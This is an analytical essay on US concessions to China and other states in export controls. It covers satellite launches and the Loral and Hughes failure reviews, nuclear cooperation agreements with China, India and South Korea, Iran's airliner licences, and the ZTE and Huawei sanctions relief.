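Washington also undermined its own threat of sanctions. American intelligence agencies publicly confirmed in September 1999 that Pakistan had M-11 missiles from China. The State Department replied that it needed a high standard of evidence. It did not make the formal finding until November 2000, and it waived the sanctions in the same announcement. The United States therefore never imposed on China the harsher sanctions that American law set for selling whole missiles.

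### The crashes and what the engineers told China

Meanwhile, Long March rockets had destroyed two Hughes satellites, Optus-B2 in December 1992 and Apstar-2 in January 1995. In February 1996 another Long March, carrying Intelsat-708, a satellite from the American company Loral, crashed into a village just after lift-off. The official death toll was six, but the true number was probably higher. Insurers would not cover more launches until outside engineers confirmed that China had found the faults.

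After the 1995 crash, Hughes concluded that wind had crushed the fairing, the nose cone that protects the satellite. Its engineers spent months discussing this with Chinese engineers. According to a later Defense Department assessment, the Hughes engineers exposed serious flaws in how China modelled the forces on the fairing. They also showed China how to improve its coupled loads analysis, which predicts how a rocket and its satellite will affect each other's vibrations in flight. A single Commerce Department licensing officer approved the release of Hughes's report without consulting the State or Defense Departments.

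The 1996 review concerned the rocket's guidance system. China Great Wall first blamed the inner frame of the inertial measurement unit, which senses the rocket's position and motion. A committee of Western engineers, led by the Loral executive Wah Lim, suggested two other possible locations for the fault and recommended tests. Chinese engineers ran tests, abandoned their first explanation and traced the fault to one of those locations. Loral had no licence for this work. The committee's secretary, a Loral engineer, faxed its report to China before American officials had seen it.

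Loral maintained that the Chinese had found the fault themselves and that it had passed on no significant technology. China's government also denied having learned anything improperly. In a July 1999 rebuttal, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1999), it said that China had "mature experience in fairing design" and had never reinforced the fairing. On the guidance fault, at least, the timing weakens Loral's claim, because the new tests began soon after the committee's meetings.

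It is less clear whether the help improved Chinese missiles. The Defense Department's technology security office concluded in 1997 that "United States national security has been harmed". The CIA looked at the same review and saw no proliferation concern. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, thought any improvement was incremental. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that American technology had gone into China's deployed intercontinental missiles, and thought help from other countries had probably mattered more. But it concluded that the information would let China improve its present and future missiles.

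These judgments conflict less than they seem to. China's deployed missiles did not use fairings, so the Hughes advice had little immediate military use. Officials most feared that Chinese engineers had learned how Western companies diagnose failures, which is useful for any rocket. After October 1996, China reported 27 consecutive successful space launches through 2002. The American advice may have contributed to that record, but China had also begun its own quality-control campaign, and nobody has separated the two effects.

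The penalties came years later and could not undo the transfer of knowledge. Lockheed Martin settled a related case, over its assessment of a Chinese satellite motor, for $13 million in 2000. Loral settled for $20 million in January 2002 without admitting or denying the charges, and the Justice Department closed its criminal investigation of both Loral and Hughes. In March 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million after the State Department charged them with 123 violations. Part of each sum went on the companies' own compliance programmes.

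### Congress moves the licences

The first Bush administration moved licensing of the less sensitive satellites from the State Department to Commerce in October 1992. In March 1996 Clinton announced that he would move the rest, overruling his Secretary of State, Warren Christopher. Moving licences to Commerce weakened a safeguard of the original bargain, because the Pentagon sent monitors only to launches that the State Department had licensed. Three Hughes launches in 1995 and 1996, including Apstar-2, therefore had no monitors.

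In April 1998 the New York Times revealed the criminal investigation of Loral and Hughes. It also emerged that Clinton had approved another Loral satellite, Chinasat-8, that February, despite a Justice Department warning that a waiver could damage any prosecution. Loral's chairman was the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. A Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced the decision, but the suspicion made the policy very hard to defend. In May the House voted 364 to 54 to ban all satellite exports to China.

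The final defence act for fiscal 1999 did not go that far. It returned commercial satellites to the State Department's Munitions List from 15 March 1999 and required a licence for any investigation of a failed launch. A president who waived the Tiananmen sanctions for a satellite now had to send Congress a detailed justification covering 13 security and economic subjects. Before missile equipment or technology could be exported to China, the president had to certify that the export would not measurably improve Chinese missiles or space rockets. The act also advised against any blanket waiver, which the National Security Council official had proposed offering Beijing seven months earlier. Clinton signed the act in October 1998 but said he "strongly opposed" the transfer of satellites to the State Department's list.

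### Delivery and lasting effect

The 1994 relief stayed in law longest, and most of the launches took place while it was in force. By March 1998 China counted 15 successful commercial launches for foreign customers since 1990. It made four commercial launches in 1998, one in 1999 and none from 2000 to 2002. The November 2000 bargain therefore produced no commercial launches. The State Department had promised to resume processing licences, but two months later it reportedly returned the Chinasat-8 application without a decision. The APMT mobile-telephone satellite received a presidential waiver in 1996, but the administration refused the export in 1999 because it feared that the Chinese army would be the user.

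Some buyers still bought American satellites and arranged launches outside China. AsiaSat launched its next Hughes satellite from Florida in April 2003. Another Hong Kong company, APT, ordered one from Loral and, when no licence for a Chinese launch came, arranged a launch with the California company Sea Launch. China's launch business lost the work, but American manufacturers kept some of the sales. Their trade association nevertheless blamed the 1999 transfer for a fall in the American share of orders for large communications satellites, from 76 percent (19 orders) in 1997 to 45 percent (13 orders) in 2000. With so few orders, a handful of contracts could account for much of the change. China also looked for other suppliers, and in 2001 its state aerospace company agreed to use parts from the French firm Alcatel in a new Chinese satellite, the Dongfanghong-4.

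The most durable gain for the United States was China's 2002 export rules, though their effect on actual exports is doubtful. American officials said NORINCO had sent missile technology to Iran even after China issued the rules. More than a decade later, the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2015) described a House committee's request for a report on China's support for Karl Lee, who had made repeated transfers to Iran.

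Later changes to the law have not favoured China. The defence act for fiscal 2013 allowed the President to return commercial satellites to Commerce's control, and the Obama administration did so for most of them in 2014. The same act barred exports of those satellites to China and launches on Chinese rockets, unless the President decided that an exception was in the national interest and notified Congress. The Tiananmen suspension also stayed in the law. A president who wanted to offer Beijing satellite launches again would have to justify the offer to Congress, but can rescind a letter to a chip-design company without doing so.

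## How long have nuclear cooperation deals lasted, and what have they delivered?

American nuclear cooperation agreements with China and India have stayed in force far longer than any of the satellite bargains, but the trade under them has been less dependable. American companies could not use China's agreement until more than twelve years after it was signed. No American company has built a reactor in India under the agreement that took effect in 2008.

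### What a 123 agreement does

A 123 agreement, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, must be in place before any major nuclear export. The President sends the text to Congress with an assessment of the proliferation risk. If the agreement meets all the Act's requirements, it can take effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress passes a resolution of disapproval. The President can veto that resolution, so opponents in effect need two-thirds of both houses to block the agreement. If the text departs from the requirements, Congress has to vote to approve it, and that approval is much harder to get.

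The other government promises to use what it receives only for peaceful purposes and not to pass it on without American consent. It also needs consent to enrich or reprocess the material. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations run on low-enriched uranium, while bombs need highly enriched uranium. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel, and the plutonium can be used in new fuel or in weapons. The United States sometimes consents in advance to such work at agreed sites.

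The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the peaceful-use pledge through inspections and accounting, together called safeguards. Under the Act, a country that is not one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. If such a country explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand the return of what it supplied. A working reactor is highly radioactive and would be hard to return, so this right probably matters more as a threat. The peaceful-use pledges have more practical value because they still cover the goods after the agreement ends.

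A 123 agreement does not authorise any shipments, so it is closer to permission to apply for licences than to a promise of goods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of reactors, their components and fuel, the Energy Department authorises transfers of know-how, and the Commerce Department licenses many of the dual-use parts in the rest of a power station. The Energy Department also keeps a list of countries to which companies may send most civil nuclear technology without seeking approval each time. China has a 123 agreement but is not on that list, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Officially Welcomes Singapore and the Philippines to the Generally Authorized Club* (2025).

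### China's twelve-year wait

American negotiators wanted a nuclear agreement ready for President Reagan's visit to Beijing in April 1984. The two governments signed one in July 1985, although China had helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. China refused to accept IAEA safeguards on American supplies, so the agreement provided for visits and exchanges of information instead. Much of the assurance about China's nuclear exports was oral, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2015 report *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, complained that the American ambassador had written down his own understanding of Chinese policy while Chinese officials "reportedly nodded their assent".

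Congress approved the agreement in December 1985 but barred export licences under it until the President certified that the arrangements for checking peaceful use would be effective, that China had given more information about its non-proliferation policy, and that Washington remained free to refuse reprocessing. The agreement entered into force that month, but neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made the certification. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Congress added the condition that China give "clear and unequivocal assurances" that it was not helping other countries to acquire nuclear explosives.

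Both governments wanted Jiang Zemin's state visit to Washington in October 1997 to be a success. China had asked for the agreement to be implemented, and American companies were lobbying for access to a market they valued at up to $50 billion. Shortly before the summit, China joined a committee of nuclear exporters and promised, in a confidential letter to Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, not to start any new nuclear projects in Iran. It also agreed to cancel the sale of a uranium conversion plant to Iran and suspended the sale of two power reactors. President Clinton certified the agreement in January 1998. The House had voted 393 to 29 to lengthen the review of his certification from 30 to 120 days, but that change never became law, and the review ended in March.

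China appears to have kept its nuclear promise about Iran. The Congressional Research Service reviewed the published American intelligence reports for 1997 to 2011 and found no nuclear cooperation with Iran by the Chinese government or Chinese companies. The missile promise of February 1992 probably lasted about eight months. One explanation is that the nuclear promise named a single country and covered large projects that would be hard to hide, while the missile promises left room for argument about components and know-how. China may also have cared less about Iran than about its ally Pakistan, where it kept building reactors.

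But the concession came too late to stop China from selling Iran uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, in 1991. Iran used it in centrifuge research. Iran later built the conversion plant itself, reportedly from Chinese designs. In 2015 American military intelligence expected Chinese suppliers to go on selling Iran dual-use goods that could serve a weapons programme.

### What the agreement delivered to China

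The certification did not immediately produce sales. By April 2000 the Energy Department had held up 16 applications to transfer technology. Washington wanted a blanket assurance that China would not pass the technology on, and China offered assurances case by case. The two governments agreed on a procedure in diplomatic notes exchanged in September 2003. In 2007, 22 years after the governments signed the agreement, the American reactor maker Westinghouse signed a contract for four of its AP1000 reactors, with an announced value of $8 billion. The reactors began commercial operation in 2018 and 2019.

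Westinghouse also agreed to transfer its technology so that Chinese companies could build the AP1000 themselves, which gave China the means to do without later American reactors. China could also develop a larger version and export it, subject to American export controls and to payment for any Westinghouse technology it contained. A law firm representing the nuclear industry estimated that American workers were doing about 30 percent of the work under the contracts in force in 2015, and Westinghouse acknowledged that the American share would fall. South Korea had bought American technology on similar terms in the 1980s. American companies at first supplied parts worth several hundred million dollars for each South Korean reactor, but by 2006 they supplied about $100 million.

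The 1985 agreement was due to expire at the end of 2015. President Obama submitted a replacement that April, and it took effect in October for 30 years, though either side may end it with a year's notice. It gives advance consent to enrichment below 20 percent and, subject to further arrangements, to reprocessing at sites open to safeguards. Some critics feared that China would take plutonium for weapons from American-designed reactors. The Congressional Research Service thought this improbable, partly because China already had a military stockpile and seemed unlikely to enlarge its arsenal much in the near future. But the arsenal has since more than doubled, from about 250 warheads by the same report's estimate to more than 600 by the Pentagon's in 2024. This growth is not evidence that anyone diverted American fuel, and the military stockpile is still some reason to think diversion unlikely.

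### Tighter licensing under the same agreement

In October 2018 the Trump administration restricted nuclear exports to China without changing the cooperation agreement. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China*, officials would presume approval for reactor equipment used in the AP1000 and its Chinese copy, the CAP1000. They would presume denial for the Hualong One, a Chinese design that competes with American reactors, and for American parts unique to the larger Chinese version of the AP1000. Protecting American companies from competition was an explicit reason for the policy.

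The rules were strictest for China General Nuclear Power Group (CGN), a state company that American prosecutors had charged in 2016 with conspiring to obtain unauthorised nuclear assistance. Officials would, by default, deny any transfer to it. In September 2021 the commission also stopped shipments to CGN of radioactive material and deuterium, a hydrogen isotope used in both reactors and some nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends Nuclear Trade With Chinese Group* (2021) links that decision to concern about China's growing weapons programme.

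The 2025 interruption probably had more to do with trade. In late May and early June the Commerce Department suspended licences that allowed American suppliers to sell parts and equipment for Chinese nuclear power stations. Reuters' *US suspends licenses to ship nuclear plant parts to China, sources say* (2025) reported that the suspensions affected business worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Reuters could not establish whether they were part of the trade war, but the timing suggests they were, since Commerce was restricting exports of ethane, jet engines and chip-design software in the same weeks. The department said only that it was reviewing exports of strategic significance.

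It is unclear what happened to these licences. By 3 July Washington had released the ethane, the software and GE Aerospace's jet engines as part of the bargain over rare earths. Reuters' *GE Allowed to Resume Jet Engine Shipments to China* (2025) mentioned the nuclear suspensions too, but did not report that they had ended. China's commerce ministry gave software, ethane and aircraft engines as examples of the resumed trade, according to UNB's *China reaffirms commitment to dialogue and cooperation following U.S. trade restrictions lift*. A few days later Mexico Business News' *US Lets GE Resume Jet Engine Exports to China’s COMAC* said Washington was still blocking nuclear equipment, though the article seems to rest on Reuters' reporting. In the July reports, neither government named nuclear parts among the goods released. The US Commerce Department keeps licensing decisions confidential,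 so it could have restored the licences later without an announcement.

Some suppliers would have needed more than a restored Commerce licence. In February 2025 the American manufacturer Curtiss-Wright had applied separately to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to export six reactor coolant pumps to China, and the commission's *Curtiss-Wright Corporation; Export License Application* opened the request to public comment and possible hearings. In 2015 the Congressional Research Service had noted a concern that the AP1000 reactor's sealed coolant pumps could help China's naval reactor programme.

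The suspension may not have hurt China much. The American Nuclear Society's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025) quotes an analyst affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said that American restrictions on chips "have real teeth" but those on nuclear equipment do not, because China has replaced so many imported parts. A Chinese analyst has some reason to play down American pressure, but the claim is roughly what one would expect, since Westinghouse spent years teaching Chinese companies to build its reactor.

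### The bargain with India

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr, 2012) recounts that the United States responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for nuclear exports, and halted its own nuclear exports to India a few years later. India remembered that a 1963 agreement had promised American fuel for the Tarapur power station for 30 years. In 1978 Congress required customers such as India to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and American deliveries stopped soon afterwards. The agreement stayed in force until 1993, but France and later others supplied the fuel.

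On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush promised to "work to achieve full civil nuclear energy cooperation with India" and to ask Congress to change the law. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India* (Squassoni, 2006) describes the offer as part of a broader U.S.-India partnership. Officials also defended the offer as a way to reduce India's carbon emissions. Many observers thought Washington mainly wanted a counterweight to China.

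In return, India promised to separate its civil nuclear sites from its military ones and open the civil sites to IAEA inspectors. Under its March 2006 plan, India would classify 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, as civil by 2014. The other eight stayed closed to inspectors, as did its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. India also said it would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, tighten its export controls and keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from countries that did not already have it.

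Three bodies had to act before trade could begin. Congress exempted India from the requirement for safeguards on all its nuclear activities in December 2006 and approved the finished agreement in October 2008. The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement in August 2008. In September the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, waived its rule against supplying a country without full safeguards. Several members had resisted and gave way only after India publicly restated its moratorium on nuclear tests.

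The 123 agreement took effect that December for 40 years. It reflects India's experience at Tarapur. The United States agreed to help India build a fuel reserve and, if supplies were interrupted, to join India in looking for other suppliers. It kept the right to take back what it had supplied, but must pay compensation if it does. Before cooperation ends, the two governments must also consider whether the reason for ending it arose from a change in India's security, which could include a nuclear test by a rival.

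### Did the deal weaken the non-proliferation rules?

Critics argued that the deal rewarded India for staying outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most countries that signed the treaty gave up nuclear weapons and received access to civil nuclear trade, but India received much the same access while keeping its weapons. India was also short of uranium at the time, and importing fuel for its civil reactors would free its own uranium for bombs. Critics added that an American exception for a friendly country would make it easier for China to make one for Pakistan.

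Supporters replied that India already had the bomb and would not give it up, so insisting on full safeguards had left most of its reactors with none. They added that India had been much more careful than Pakistan or China about spreading weapons technology, and that inspectors would see more of the Indian programme after the deal than before. They also pointed out that a weapons programme needs far less uranium than a fleet of power reactors, so India could always have supplied the military first.

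The reply on uranium is plausible but hard to test. Outside estimates of India's arsenal rose from 60 or 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in 2025, but Pakistan's grew at a similar pace without a waiver, and the rivalry between them may explain most of the increase. India has not tested a weapon since 1998. The objection about precedent is better supported. China agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, which the State Department called inconsistent with China's commitments to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China had been helping Pakistan since long before 2005, but the Indian exception made that help harder to condemn. The damage has been limited, since no other country has obtained a formal waiver like India's.

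### Why India bought no American reactors

Liability for accidents remained an obstacle even after exports were legally permitted. In most countries with nuclear power, only the plant's operator is liable for an accident. India's parliament passed a different rule in 2010, influenced by the 1984 gas leak at the American-owned Union Carbide plant in Bhopal. The Indian operator had to compensate victims first, but could then recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment or services had caused the accident. Westinghouse and General Electric were unwilling to take on that risk.

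In 2015 Obama and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced an understanding on liability, based partly on an Indian insurance pool. In 2016 they welcomed preparatory work on six Westinghouse AP1000 reactors in Andhra Pradesh and hoped for a contract by June 2017. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, and no contract followed. India did import uranium from several countries, including Kazakhstan and Canada, and Russia expanded the power station it was building at Kudankulam. The waiver Washington had worked to obtain therefore helped other suppliers more than it helped American reactor makers. Bush's defenders would say reactors were never the main purpose, and American arms sales to India did grow from almost nothing to billions of dollars.

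Both governments removed obstacles in 2025. In January the United States took three Indian nuclear organisations off the Entity List, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which is central to India's weapons programme. In March the Energy Department authorised the American company Holtec to share the design of a small reactor with Indian partners. In December India's parliament replaced the liability law and opened nuclear power to private companies. Under the new law an operator can recover money from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or someone caused the damage deliberately. This removes the suppliers' main legal complaint, but price and financing remain obstacles, and even a power station ordered immediately afterwards would take years to build.

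### Iran's airliners

In the 2015 nuclear deal, which was not a 123 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its enrichment and more inspections. In return, the United States promised to license sales of airliners and parts for civil use, among other relief from sanctions. European manufacturers needed those licences too, because their aircraft contained enough American parts to fall under American rules.

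The Treasury began to issue the licences in September 2016. Iran's national airline, Iran Air, ordered 80 aircraft from Boeing, 100 from Airbus and later 20 from ATR, a European maker of turboprops. It received three from Airbus, 13 from ATR and none from Boeing. New airliners take years to build, and many banks were afraid to finance the sales.

On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal, objecting that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. International inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. The Treasury said it would revoke the aircraft licences after a 90-day wind-down. The last five ATR aircraft reached Tehran on 5 August, a day before sanctions returned. Iran kept the aircraft, and in 2019 it began to exceed the limits on enrichment.

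The licensing promise in the Iran nuclear deal lasted less than two and a half years from the date it took effect. Obama had treated the deal as a political commitment rather than a treaty, so Trump could end American participation by presidential decision. Majorities in both houses of Congress had opposed the deal, but the 58 senators against it were too few to force a final vote or to reach the two-thirds needed to override the veto Obama had promised.

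Legal form is only part of the explanation, because the agreement with China also allows either government to leave after a year's notice. But a president who wants to put pressure on China's nuclear industry can hold back licences, as Trump did in 2018 and 2025, without leaving the agreement and giving up China's pledges on peaceful use. In Iran's case, Trump objected to the whole deal, and the aircraft licences ended with it, even though Boeing stood to lose orders with a list price of more than $16 billion.

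### South Korea's promised enrichment rights

The latest nuclear concession came alongside a trade deal. South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, and Washington lowered its tariffs on South Korean goods to 15 percent. In the joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States said it "supports the process that will lead to" South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. South Korea's 123 agreement, in force since 2015, requires American consent for both. The United States did not give that consent in the fact sheet, and it made its support subject to the existing agreement and American law.

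Formal talks on carrying out the summit agreements did not open until 2 June 2026, in Seoul (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). The two sides had planned another round for July but had not set a date by 23 July, when IANS's *South Korean FM urges faster progress in talks with Rubio* (2026) described Washington as preoccupied with the conflict in the Middle East.

By September the nuclear question had become linked to South Korea's promised investment. *272조 대미 투자, 막판에 발목 잡은 '원전'...한미 협상 왜 늦어지나* (김, 2026), an article on the South Korean site Newsway, reports that the governments postponed signing a memorandum on $200 billion of it. They disagreed over whether to use Westinghouse's reactor or a South Korean one, and over South Korean participation in a reprocessing project, which the American side wanted to tie to the investment. If that account is right, Washington was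 using a concession it had already announced to bargain over the terms of the investment.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In the Segye Ilbo newspaper article *‘팩트시트 이행’ 1년간 한발짝도 못 나가… 한·미 현안 동력 잃나*, 박 (2026) reported no progress in a year on carrying out the fact sheet, and said that results on its newer nuclear promises could now be harder to achieve. Congress would have to review a revised 123 agreement. Consent to reprocessing under the existing agreement would face a shorter review, since the Atomic Energy Act requires a report to Congress and a wait of 15 days of session. Either route needs an administration willing to consent. A year after the fact sheet, South Korea still had no new right to enrich or reprocess.

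## What became of the concessions on ZTE and Huawei?

The relief that ZTE obtained in July 2018 still appears to be in force more than eight years later, although the company has since lost much of its American market for other reasons. Huawei's relief was less secure. In 2019, President Trump promised President Xi Jinping that American companies could keep selling to Huawei. Those companies later received licences worth tens of billions of dollars, but the Biden administration revoked the most prominent ones in 2024.

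ZTE and Huawei are Chinese companies that make telephone networks and smartphones. American officials accused both of breaking sanctions on Iran, and Trump intervened for both after hearing from Xi. But ZTE signed a detailed settlement, while the promise about Huawei was a remark at a press conference.

### The ban that stopped ZTE

From 2010 to 2016 ZTE shipped telecommunications equipment containing American parts to Iran, in breach of the US embargo. It also shipped equipment to North Korea. BIS added ZTE to the Entity List in March 2016 but, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, issued a series of temporary licences to soften the effect. A year later ZTE settled with the Commerce, Justice and Treasury Departments. It admitted 380 violations of the export rules and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, of which it had to pay $892 million at once. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial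 order but suspended it on condition that ZTE kept to the agreement. ZTE said it would come off the Entity List that same month, according to RCR Wireless.

In March 2018 ZTE told BIS that it had made false statements about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. ZTE had instead rewarded the illegal work with bonuses, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*. BIS activated the denial order on 15 April. The order barred American firms from supplying ZTE, directly or through a third country, until March 2025, as RCR Wireless' *U.S. bans American firms from selling to Chinese vendor ZTE* (2018) reported.

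Little more than three weeks later, ZTE told investors in a filing that its "major operating activities" had ceased (quoted in Meyer, 2018, *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*). The company's phones used American chips, mostly from Qualcomm, and Google's Android operating system, while its fibre-optic networks depended on American components (Zhang and Mcmorrow, 2018). Switching to a different chip takes months, because the manufacturer has to redesign the phone's circuit board and rewrite software. The ban also covered updates and patches for equipment already in use, according to *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE*, a note by the law firm Wiley. ZTE therefore could not properly maintain the networks it had already sold. The temporary licences of 2016 had prevented these problems.

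### Trump's favour and the second settlement

Chinese officials objected to the ban at trade talks in Beijing in early May 2018. On 13 May Trump tweeted that he and Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", because China had lost too many jobs to the ban. He said he was reconsidering the penalties as a personal favour to Xi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts ban on ZTE*. Bown (2020) concluded in *Export Controls* that Trump had brought an enforcement case directly into his trade negotiations.

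What China gave in return is much less clear. About a week after the tweet, the two governments announced the outline of a deal in which Washington would withdraw its tariff threats and China would buy more American goods. Nextgov's *ZTE Kerfuffle Shows Cybersecurity Doesn't Operate in a Vacuum* described relief for ZTE as a possible incentive in those talks. The outline deal soon collapsed, and the first American tariffs took effect a week before BIS lifted the ban. Later in July, Qualcomm abandoned its purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP because Chinese regulators had not approved it. ZTE still got its relief because it had met the terms of a separate agreement with BIS.

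ZTE signed that agreement, the *Superseding Settlement Agreement* with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), on 7 June. The company had to pay $1 billion within 60 days and place another $400 million in escrow at an American bank for ten years as security against violations. Within 30 days it had to replace its entire board and dismiss every manager at or above the rank of senior vice president. BIS would choose a compliance coordinator, paid by ZTE for ten years, with a staff of at least six and access to ZTE's records, premises and employees. American officials could also make visits in China to check how ZTE used American goods, without following the two governments' usual understanding on such visits.

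The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed a new ten-year denial order on ZTE but suspended it. If ZTE breaks the conditions, BIS can take the $400 million in escrow and activate the order, and ZTE has given up its right to appeal. On 13 July, once ZTE had funded the escrow account, BIS ended the ban with its *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). The Los Angeles Times put ZTE's total losses at $3 billion or more.

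The Commerce Department called these the harshest penalties and strictest compliance measures ever imposed in such a case. They were harsher than those of 2017, and ZTE had to stay in business for the department to monitor it for ten years. But the department had already decided that lying to it deserved a seven-year ban, and the President overruled it for reasons unrelated to the lie. Another Chinese company in the same position might reasonably conclude that Beijing's bargaining power mattered as much as the company's own conduct.

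### The market ZTE lost instead

Members of Congress from both parties tried to restore the ban. A House committee unanimously amended a spending bill to stop Trump from lifting it. The Senate's defence bill would have required the Commerce Department to reinstate the ban unless the President made a special certification. The House defence bill only restricted government purchases of ZTE equipment. The final law, which Trump signed in August 2018, followed the House version and did not restrict ZTE's access to American parts.

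Section 889 of that law instead barred federal agencies from buying ZTE and Huawei equipment, and from dealing with contractors that relied on it. The *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Order* (2026) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, describes the restrictions that followed. In March 2020 Congress passed a law to keep risky equipment out of American networks and remove any already there. The FCC put both companies on its first "Covered List" of such equipment a year later. In November 2022, after another act of Congress, it stopped approving their new equipment on the list. A company cannot legally sell a new phone or router in the United States without that approval. ZTE had been one of the country's largest sellers of smartphones before the 2018 ban.

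The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, complained in April that the restrictions still let Americans use older equipment from these companies because the FCC had approved it earlier. In June the FCC banned imports of more Chinese network equipment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Expands Covered List Ban* (2026). In August it proposed a penalty of $188,491 against ZTE and the radio maker Hytera for failing to identify all their affiliates that make listed equipment. The proposed penalty is far smaller than the 2018 one, but it shows that the FCC was still watching ZTE closely.

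None of these measures broke the 2018 settlement. Under its twelfth paragraph, no outside understanding can change the terms, and the agreement does not limit what any other American agency may do. Whatever Trump told Xi, ZTE obtained only the right to buy American goods. For ZTE to keep its American customers too, Beijing would have needed a promise covering the FCC, the Pentagon and Congress, and no president could have made that promise for Congress.

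The settlement also survived a violation of ZTE's criminal probation. In March 2022 a federal judge in Texas found that ZTE had violated the probation, over visa fraud involving a former employee, but ended the probation without further punishment. The BIS settlement required ZTE to comply with its criminal sentence, so BIS could arguably have revived the ban, but it did not.

A larger threat emerged in December 2025, when *Exclusive-China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US* (Freifeld and Lynch, 2025) reported that ZTE might pay more than $1 billion to resolve foreign bribery allegations. ZTE's profit the year before was $1.16 billion, according to *China's ZTE Could Face Over $1 Billion U.S. Penalty* (Modern Diplomacy, 2025), which added that the Commerce Department could restore the ban if it found a breach of the 2018 agreement. Bribing a foreign official does not in itself violate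 export rules, so prosecutors would probably have to find some further connection to those rules. The suspended order remains a threat until June 2028.

### Huawei and the promise at Osaka

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, as trade talks were breaking down. It alleged that Huawei had violated sanctions on Iran and obstructed the investigation. American officials also feared that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on other countries' networks.

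A few days later BIS issued its temporary general licence. Customers could keep their existing Huawei networks running and Huawei could update phones already on sale, but the licence did not cover parts for new products. It mostly protected existing buyers of Huawei equipment, including small telephone companies in rural America. BIS extended it several times before letting it expire in August 2020.

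On 29 June 2019, after meeting Xi at the G20 summit in Osaka, Trump promised to allow new sales to Huawei. "U.S. companies can sell their equipment to Huawei," he told reporters, according to the White House transcript. He limited this to equipment that posed "no great national emergency problem" and said the two sides would leave other questions about Huawei until the end of the trade talks. In return, China would start buying large amounts of American farm produce while the talks continued. Trump also agreed not to add tariffs for the time being. In *Tweets of June 29, 2019* (Trump, 2019), he attributed the decision on Huawei to requests from American technology companies and from Xi, so the promise was partly a concession to American sellers.

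The two governments published no list of products, no quantities and no date. Caixin Global's *Trump Says America to Resume Sales to Huawei* (2019) reported that a Chinese envoy welcomed the promise "if the U.S. can commit to its words". Within a day, Trump's economic adviser, Larry Kudlow, said this was no "amnesty" and Huawei was still on the Entity List, according to RCR Wireless' *Trump makes U-turn and says US firms will be able to sell*. Officials described the permitted goods as general merchandise. GZERO Media (2019) pointed out that if Huawei could buy such goods from almost anyone, Xi had not gained much. It also argued that bargaining over Huawei undermined the American case to allies that the company was a security threat.

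Both sides abandoned the rest of the Osaka bargain within about six weeks. In July Trump complained that China was not buying the farm goods, and on 1 August he announced new tariffs. China then suspended its purchases. On 19 August BIS added dozens of Huawei's affiliates to the Entity List. But in November the Commerce Department began granting licences for sales to Huawei. The trade agreement the two countries signed in January 2020 did not settle Huawei's position, even though Trump had said he would leave that issue until the end of the talks.

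Senators of both parties objected to using Huawei as a bargaining chip. Marco Rubio, a Republican, threatened a bill to make the ban permanent, which he said would have enough votes to override a veto. Congress never passed such a bill, but a president who lifted all the restrictions on Huawei would have had to expect a fight with Congress.

### Foreign chips blocked, American chips licensed

Huawei designed many of its best chips itself and had the Taiwanese company TSMC make them. The original listing did little to stop this, because American export rules usually did not cover chips made in Taiwan. In May 2020 BIS extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with certain American equipment or software. In August it extended them again to chips that Huawei had not designed. Since nearly every advanced factory used American equipment, Huawei could not avoid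 the rules by changing supplier.

That spring, Bown had described an earlier version of this plan as a bet that a company like TSMC would rather lose Huawei's orders than access to American equipment. He warned that foreign chipmakers might replace the equipment instead. The bet succeeded in the short run, as TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020.

In the same year, BIS licensed Intel to sell laptop processors to Huawei, and Qualcomm to sell it chips for 4G phones. Clarke explains in *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei* that BIS generally refused licences for items related to 5G. This policy broadly fits what Trump had said at Osaka, but lobbying by American chipmakers may have influenced it as much as his promise did.

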